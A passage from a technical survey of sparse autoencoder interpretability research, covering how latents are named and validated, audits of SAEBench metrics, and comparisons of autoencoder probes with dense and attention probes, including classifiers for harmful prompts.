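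In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate embeddings and unembeddings, the latents that match input tokens are mostly in the first third of the layers. Hardly any latents in the earliest layers match output tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Naming latents only by the words they promote would therefore miss most of the early ones that have a clear meaning.

To check these matches, Liu and Deng set latents to zero on the texts that activated them most. This typically changed the score of a semantic latent's best token by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of similar size. A larger change is expected for semantic latents, because they were selected for having directions that line up with a token's unembedding, and removing such a direction should change that token's score.

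Other latents are not clearly tied to any words but affect attention. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify latents that should strongly affect which tokens the next layer attends to. On a typical text, removing these latents changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing comparison latents did. A summary of triggering texts or a list of promoted words would not reveal this role.

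### Training a model to describe directions

A language model can also learn to put a direction into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give a model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and add the latent's direction to its activations on part of the prompt:

h′ = h + α·n·d/‖d‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. They then train the later layers to produce the latent's description from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically generated descriptions for many open dictionaries. After training, the model can describe a new latent from its direction, without example texts. Natural language autoencoders, a related method, describe whole activations in words.

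With Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training descriptions, the generated descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of new latents, as judged by a language model, compared with 1.6% before training. The trained model also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training. Separate models trained for later layers did worse. The one for the latest layer, trained on half as many descriptions, reached 27%. These figures cover only latents whose Neuronpedia descriptions had passed a quality filter, so agreement across a whole dictionary could be lower.

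When the trained model's description differs from Neuronpedia's, the model isn't always wrong. For one latent, Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model gives "forever", the word on which the latent fires most strongly in varied contexts. But strong activations alone aren't enough to show which description is better, as the buffer latent showed. Meng and colleagues argue that describing a latent from its direction avoids the superficiality of descriptions based on texts. But their training descriptions came from the passages that activate each latent most strongly, and they accept that their model may inherit errors from those descriptions.

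In one experiment, researchers added the directions for two latents, "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", and the model described the result as "love of coffee". The researchers selected this example, but it suggests that the model does more than look up the nearest description from its training.

### Looking for counterexamples

A description written in one attempt may fit the texts the model was shown and fail on others. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) develops this into a repeated experiment. An agent proposes competing descriptions, writes prompts that should separate them, measures the latent's activations and repeats the process.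 For a latent that might represent either "medical diagnosis" or "finding out what is wrong", a useful prompt would be a mechanic's report about a gearbox.

For Gemma 2 models, the agent's descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. Each comes with a record of the tests behind it, so another researcher can look for a case the agent missed. The agent can distinguish only between the explanations it generates. Liu and Deng cite *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, a 2025 paper by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, for the finding that ordinary automatic descriptions are superficial and oversimplified.

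Vague wording makes a feature's description harder to prove wrong. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language. Its descriptions were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent.

### Matching features to existing tags

Jørgensen and Hansen instead take names from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and they treat the latent as predicting the tag if that share is above a threshold. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one that gives the highest score.

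The score is a version of F1, which combines precision and recall. Let TP be the number of posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it predicts a tag that the post lacks, and FN the number where it misses the tag. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN), where k = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag and π₀ is a reference share. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The calibrated version estimates what F1 would be if every tag appeared on the same share of posts, π₀. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to one in a thousand.

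Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so π is 0.01 and k is about 10. Each false positive then counts ten times:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 30% of tokens | 50 | 2 | 50 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Ordinary F1 is almost the same for both thresholds, but calibrated F1 is much higher with the higher threshold. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the higher threshold helps because users often don't tag secondary topics. A post about doctoral applications may mention Europe but have no "Europe" tag, and a latent for Europe that fires there would count as wrong. The higher threshold limits the comparison to posts in which the topic comes up often.

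Here the latent predicts the label, whereas in automated interpretation the description predicts the latent, so precision and recall have different meanings. A latent that fires only on posts about baseball pitchers would have high precision and low recall for the label "baseball", because the label is broader than the latent. In automated interpretation, high precision and low recall mean that the description is too narrow.

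The first of three filters removes tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts, because their scores are unreliable. The second removes latents with a low output score, an existing measure of how useful a latent is likely to be for steering. The third keeps the 50 best pairs of latents and tags. Many of the resulting labels worked well in steering tests.

With 50 pairs from each of 11 forums, this method can name at most 550 of the roughly 131,000 latents in a layer. It brings back the limits of a fixed vocabulary, which Feldhus and Kopf give as the reason researchers turned to free descriptions. No tag corresponds to the latent for "make sure" or the one for words beginning with "buff". The best match for a latent with no exact tag may be too broad or merely related. A larger tag collection would help with topics, but people rarely tag posts for grammar, spelling or tone.

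### When the label depends on the dataset

A label can pass every test on one dataset and fail on another. Jørgensen and Hansen cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, appeared to mean different things depending on the dataset they used to interpret it. One possible explanation is that the neuron is polysemantic and each dataset contains only some of the things that activate it.

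A latent with a single meaning can cause the same problem. Suppose a latent represents "finding out what is wrong", but a researcher studies it using only hospital letters. The label "medical diagnosis" could then have perfect precision and recall, even on new hospital letters. The mistake would appear only when someone tested the label on other text, such as posts from a car-repair forum. Held-out texts therefore need to include kinds of material that the researcher didn't use when choosing the label.

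The dataset also limits which latents can be named. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% in an average layer never fired on their 10 million tokens. On a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired. Descriptions based on the two collections had median detection scores of 74% and 76%, but a given latent might still get a different description from each.

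Researchers often look for latents by searching these descriptions, so they can miss a latent that has the wrong name. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a concept word and returns latents whose automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia are similar to it. In multiple layers of Gemma 2 2B, a search for "fox" returned latents related to Fox News.

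## How discovered features are validated

A latent can have an accurate description and still not match anything the language model represents. Researchers can't compare latents directly with a real model's ground-truth features because nobody knows what those features are. They instead use artificial data with known features, comparisons with randomised autoencoders and models, dictionaries built from labelled examples, and suites of standard tests.

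### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 features with random directions:

h = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ is its strength, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. On average, 20 features were present at once. The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on this data. Each had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the truth, which nobody can arrange for a real model. They then calculated

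explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

recovery of fᵢ = highest cosine similarity between fᵢ and any latent's direction

In one version of the data, every feature was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent. In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

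The version with equally common features is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show an autoencoder has found the right features. With unequal frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder that finds only those can still reconstruct much of the data. When all features are equally common, an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well but misses nearly all the features must be using the wrong directions. This is possible because, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same activation.

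The failure depends on the set-up. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that a standard autoencoder recovered the features of another artificial dataset almost perfectly, provided it had enough latents and the L1 penalty was within a certain range. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier tests of this kind typically used dictionaries only about twice as large as the number of dimensions, while theirs was 32 times as large, as is common in practice. Their artificial data may also be unusually crowded, with 20 active features for every 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions in their main experiments on a real model.

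Features in this data also occur independently, unlike properties of real text, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated and nested features. With 20 active latents, the average best similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Matryoshka autoencoders, designed to protect general features, did worst even on this nested data.

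### Autoencoders with random parts

With a real model, researchers can at least test whether an autoencoder that learned less would score worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The frozen-encoder version keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and learns only the firing threshold and the directions. The soft-frozen-decoder version lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at or above 0.8.

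The versions were compared on several tests, including sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a labelled concept, then trains a small classifier on those latents alone. Causal editing uses RAVEL, a dataset of facts about cities and other entities. For example, the test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of 160 active latents.

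| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability (how accurately a language model predicts a latent's firing from its description), 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly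 better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

Some of the ties in causal editing are also uninformative. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, the trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52, so probably none of them edited much.

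The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of being within the permitted distance of any given feature. But a direction can be useful without reaching the feature. If the starting direction r is at right angles to a feature f, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This freedom doesn't explain the whole result, though, because raising the required similarity to 0.95 cuts the reachable similarity with f to about 0.31, yet the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

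Freezing the decoder has another weakness as a baseline. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and sparse probing and interpretability scores depend only on that. Chanin (2026) showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions in a trained autoencoder, so that each latent wrote some other latent's direction. The probing and interpretability scores stayed the same, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer baseline for probing and interpretability. It did worse on both, with a probing score of 0.64 against 0.72 and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

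Chanin also tested an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder were both random. It scored lower than the trained one on all six measures, including 0.69 against 0.79 for interpretability and 0.74 against 0.86 for sparse probing with five latents. However, both of the random autoencoder's scores are well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Almost any concept will correlate with a few of thousands of random directions, so a probing score of 0.74 is hard to judge without a random dictionary's score for comparison.

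A high score therefore doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but none of this shows that trained autoencoders have failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary autoencoders on its activations. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, descriptions of latents predicted which tokens activated them about as well whether the model was trained or random. The difference between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

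A random network can produce describable latents because it passes on the structure of the text. If an activation is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z the strengths, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. A latent can therefore fire on every occurrence of "hospital" in a network that has learned nothing, and "the word hospital" would describe it perfectly. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector as a control, the descriptions did little better than chance.

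Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while latents in random models tended to fire on only one token or a few. A latent that responds to "biopsy", "the scan showed" and "it's probably flu" would therefore be better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "diagnosis", even if their descriptions scored equally well. The researchers don't rule out that autoencoders capture more from trained models than from random ones, but they object to using the average interpretability score as evidence of this.

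### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

When researchers already understand a narrow task, they can build a dictionary from labels and check how close an autoencoder comes to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) had found that some attention heads detect which name is repeated and where, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

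Three attributes describe every such prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each attribute its own vector, such as

u(object = Mary) = average activation when the object is Mary − average activation over all prompts

They approximate the activation for a prompt as the overall average plus the three vectors that apply. Suppose activations have two numbers and the overall average is (1, 1). If prompts with Mary as the object average (3, 1) and those with John average (1, 2), subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for John. To change the object from Mary to John, they subtract (2, 0) and add (0, 1), which turns an activation of (4, 0) into (2, 1).

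The dictionaries were put through three tests. The first replaces activations with their reconstructions and checks whether the model still gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. On unmodified prompts, the correct name's log-probability exceeds the other name's by about 3.3 on average, which makes it roughly 27 times as probable. A companion check removes the reconstruction and keeps only its error, which should eliminate the correct name's advantage.

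The second test, for control, is to edit one attribute in an activation and check whether the model predicts the same next token as it would with the activation from a prompt that really had the new value. An autoencoder may have no single latent for "the object is Mary", so the researchers let it use whichever latents bring the activation closest to the target, usually by removing one and adding another. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order could then pass by replacing the whole activation, so they also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

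The third test measures whether latents match the attributes or simple combinations of them. Many matched at least one attribute or combination with an F1 score above 0.8.

Standard ReLU autoencoders reconstructed the relevant information well when trained on the task's own sentences, but not when trained on general web text. Even those trained on the task were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Two newer designs came close to it, the TopK autoencoder and the gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Makelov had presented the steering result at a 2024 workshop under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. The match was achieved under favourable conditions. The successful autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this one type, and the TopK version had three active latents,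 the same as the number of attributes. Few users would have an autoencoder whose training fits their question so closely.

Makelov and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder, and it was significantly worse at control. The soft-frozen decoder's strong causal editing scores on Gemma don't necessarily contradict this, because that decoder could adjust its directions, and the fully frozen one also did poorly on Gemma, at 0.55. The tests also differ. When an edit may swap only one latent for another, each direction has to be right on its own, whereas RAVEL's editor can transfer a larger set of latents whose errors may cancel.

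### SAEBench and its audit

Developers who propose a new autoencoder design usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench. Besides sparse probing, interpretability and causal editing, the suite contains two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on a probe.

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a deliberately biased probe. If every doctor in its training texts is male and every nurse female, a probe for profession can rely on gender. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and calculates

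SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy of the biased probe) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy of the biased probe)

If the biased probe is 60% accurate on balanced texts, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and removal raises the biased one to 75%, the score is 0.5. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and compares that probe's drop in accuracy with the average drop for other professions' probes. If accuracy falls by 20 points for the nurse probe and by an average of 5 points for the others, the score is 0.15.

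sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench, extends sparse probing from 5 datasets to 113, which come from a study that compared autoencoders with ordinary probes. SAEBench also tests for feature absorption, the removal of knowledge from a model, and the structure of the latents. Chanin, who helped develop SAEBench, audited the six measures of general quality but not these.

The audit first ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any variation in the score must be noise. The last column of the table shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, when each is scored once, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

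| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, two autoencoders would have to differ by almost the entire average score for a single run of each to tell them apart. Sparse probing on five datasets is also fairly noisy, and the gap of 0.03 between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is too small to establish with one run of each.

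Chanin then measured autoencoders repeatedly during training, when a sensible quality score should rise. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell. With only 10 removed, SCR still fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison.

The third check used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on it and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing ranked the autoencoders in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for properties made from features that the dictionaries had room to learn. TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of about zero. SCR with 10 latents looked acceptable, at 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. One plausible reason is that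 removing a few latents from a good dictionary is enough to eliminate gender, and removing hundreds more destroys information about profession.

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP and finds sae-probes the most reliable measure. Interpretability and causal editing could not be tested on SynthSAEBench, which contains no language, so the audit shows that these measures are fairly repeatable but not that they agree with ground truth. Sparse probing also has a ceiling, since with 16 latents nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders.

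Even the better measures do not reliably detect the small differences that developers care about. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, differing in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly separated the variants from noise: four reconstruction measures, causal editing, and sae-probes with one and with five latents. On sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. When a new design beats an old one by a small margin in a single training run, the difference may be due to the seed.

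### Whether latents separate concepts better than neurons do

Sparse autoencoders were meant to replace polysemantic neurons with cleaner units, and Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, test whether they do. They take datasets whose texts or words belong to labelled classes, such as news about world affairs, sport, business or science. For each unit, they compare the distributions of its values across the k classes:

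separation = √([H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution for class i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if the unit's distributions are the same for every class and 1 if they never overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, average separation on the news dataset was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for latents in a dictionary of about 16,000, and 0.71 for latents in a dictionary of about 65,000. On a dataset of emotions, it was 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45, respectively.

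The comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues favours latents in two ways. First, it gives a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one class. A latent that fires on a single news article would get this score whatever it responds to, while most of the model's own units are active all the time. Larger dictionaries tend to have more latents that rarely fire, which could explain part of their advantage. An autoencoder with random weights and the same sparsity would show how much, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Second, the "neurons" are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons, which makes them easier to beat.

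An intervention experiment gives better support. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one class while leaving the others intact. Their method estimates the probability p that each value of a unit came from the target class. If the value lies in the usual range for that class, the method multiplies it by 1 − p. On the news dataset, editing neurons reduced accuracy for the target class by 35 percentage points more than for the other classes. Editing latents in the larger dictionary increased this difference to 60 points. Latents did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons across datasets, dictionaries and two measures of success. When the researchers instead set the most active units to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40. The benefit therefore depends on an editing method that uses the labels to decide how much of each value to remove.

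### What the tests need people to label

An autoencoder learns without labels, but most of these tests need them. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP use labelled texts, RAVEL uses known facts about entities, and the supervised dictionary uses the names and their order. The latent that responds to "make sure" and the one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text would not raise an autoencoder's score on any of them. An autoencoder with more latents like these could score lower than one with more latents for professions and languages.

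The labels also cover very little of a dictionary. With five latents for each of its 113 datasets, sae-probes covers at most 565 latents, less than 1% of the dictionary of about 65,000 that Chanin used to measure noise.

People may also label properties that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing attributes that earlier experiments had linked to the model's computation, and they found this choice crucial to approximating the activations. Choosing attributes this way requires understanding the task in detail before the evaluation starts. Such understanding is rare outside simple, templated sentences and doesn't exist for most latents in a large dictionary.

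Reconstruction and interpretability scores do not need labelled concepts, but an autoencoder can reconstruct well from the wrong directions, and latents from a random model can have accurate descriptions. Artificial data also avoids human labels, but its designers have to decide what a feature is. In both artificial datasets used here, every feature is a single fixed direction, so success on them would not show how an autoencoder handles concepts that lie along a curve, such as the days of the week.

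## Detecting a concept chosen in advance

Suppose someone wants to flag every message that contains a medical diagnosis. They already know the concept and have some labelled messages, so they only have to choose what to feed the classifier. A dense probe is the ordinary logistic probe, which weighs every number in the raw activation h. An autoencoder probe, the kind that sparse probing uses, runs h through a trained encoder first and weighs only k selected latents:

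p = σ(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_k z_k + b)

The autoencoder probe needs labels too, both to select its latents and to fit their weights. The comparison tests whether a dictionary learned from unlabelled text helps a probe perform better with the same labels.

### Why a few latents might work better

A dense probe with 4,096 weights can easily separate ten labelled texts by accident. A latent that rarely fires is much less likely to do so. If an unrelated latent fires on 1% of texts, the chance that it fires on all five positive texts and none of the negative ones is about 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Such a coincidence is unlikely even in a dictionary of 131,000 latents, so a latent that does match almost certainly responds to something the five texts share, though this could be something other than the intended concept, such as formal prose.

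Researchers therefore hoped that fewer, cleaner inputs would make a classifier less sensitive to small samples and wrong labels. If the latents matched concepts that the model uses, the classifier should also work better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The obvious objection is that encoding an activation cannot add information. The encoder calculates the latents z from h alone, so

I(z; y) ≤ I(h; y)

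where y is the label and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Given unlimited labelled texts and a classifier that could learn any pattern, a probe on h would do at least as well as one on z. Autoencoders also lose useful information in practice. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) describes detectors that try to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. They did worse on an autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, and detectors trained on the reconstruction error recovered much of the lost signal.

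But real probes have limited data and usually draw flat boundaries, so they can still do better on the latents than on the activation, even though the latents contain no extra information. In the earlier example with zebras, tigers, lions and cows, no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. The latents ReLU(1 − a + b) and ReLU(1 + a − b) add up to 2 for both striped animals and 3 for both plain ones, so a linear probe on these two latents can separate the groups. Experiments are needed to tell whether real dictionaries help in this way often enough to make up for the information they lose.

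### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some are easy, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and others are hard, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text, at the layer where ordinary probes did best on average, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their autoencoder probes used 16 or 128 latents, drawn from dictionaries containing about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

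With so many methods, some autoencoder probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every method in a toolkit, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then looks at the test data. In this "quiver of arrows" test, they compared a toolkit of baselines alone with the same toolkit plus autoencoder probes. They scored each toolkit by its AUROC on the test data, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

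| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training texts, balanced classes) | Toolkit with and without them | Slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Toolkit with and without them | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive texts | Toolkit with and without them | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
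| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One autoencoder probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Unfamiliar text | 8 datasets with altered test texts | One autoencoder probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. Based on validation results, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks in standard conditions and for as many as 40 in the harder conditions. However, these probes didn't improve the average result on the test data.

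The result for scarce data counts most against the original hope, because a sparse basis had the clearest theoretical advantage there. Autoencoder probes also did better when they were less sparse, with more latents in the probe and more active latents per token in the dictionary. Dictionary size mattered little. Across eight autoencoder designs published in 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

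In one of the failures on unfamiliar text, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test texts were translated into French. A single latent with the right description had an AUROC of 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This is the gap between a latent and a concept that earlier sections described, and it wasn't apparent from the latent's description.

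Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods. Early results seemed to show an advantage on noisy datasets, but the researchers had been taking the best test score, and the advantage disappeared when they chose methods by validation score. A reader's comment on their post fairly objects that the final design used the same layer for every task, although a model may represent some concepts with a few clean features only at other layers. Dense probes can still detect such concepts by combining many weak signals, which a probe limited to a few latents cannot do, so even a perfect dictionary might have performed worse on some tasks. The objection matters less to someone who wants the best detector at a given layer.

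### Bad labels and accidental clues

Latents have descriptions, so a person can read what an autoencoder probe relies on. Kantamneni and colleagues used these descriptions to look for faults in the datasets. One dataset labels texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and a single latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. They then checked the last token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In another dataset, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78.

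They found a different fault in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that were labelled grammatical. They then used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from 25% of the labels. Native speakers in the original CoLA study disagreed with only 13%, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

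On sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. A classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with the dataset, so one that fits the dataset's labels less closely automatically does better on these sentences. The ranking is therefore not good evidence of robustness. All three had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the latent must have lost on the correctly labelled sentences roughly what it gained on the mislabelled ones.

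Ordinary probes could find the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the dense probe for ChatGPT texts over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences. Kantamneni and Engels still found the autoencoder route considerably easier in practice, because public descriptions of the latents already existed. They also suspect that the dense method would miss an accidental clue that ranked only second or third in importance. The descriptions need checking, however, since a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

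### Reading the whole text

These results seemed to contradict an earlier result from Anthropic. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported preliminary experiments on recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either raw activations or autoencoder features, and tested them on several other sets. Features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets. On a set translated into other languages or encoded, such as in base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

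The features did best when the researchers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling. A prompt may mention a pathogen early on and end with a polite request, so using only the last token can miss the pathogen. Max-pooling suits features because each one is meant to have its own meaning. It works poorly on raw activations because their coordinates are arbitrary, so a coordinate's highest value over 500 tokens gives little information.

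Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their datasets. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baselines a way to read the whole text, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + a_n(v·h_n)

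Here hₜ is the activation for token t, v is a learned direction, and the weights aₜ sum to 1 and depend on a second learned direction. When attention probes were included among the baselines, the autoencoder's share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of its apparent advantage came from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that used a single token.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that max-pooled latents beat raw activations. It also reports that adding a prompt about the task before recording the activations improves a dense probe. This helped most with little training data and with unfamiliar test texts, where researchers had expected autoencoders to help. An October 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, concludes that the positive and negative results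 need not conflict, because the studies differ in their pooling, classifiers, selected latents and baselines. Pooling alone doesn't explain every difference in their results.

Where features did worse than raw activations in Anthropic's study, adding a prediction based on the reconstruction error (the part of the activations the features fail to capture) closed the gap. Oddly, the error alone worked about as well as the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage leaves a small remnant of every feature in the error, though they did not test this.

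### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

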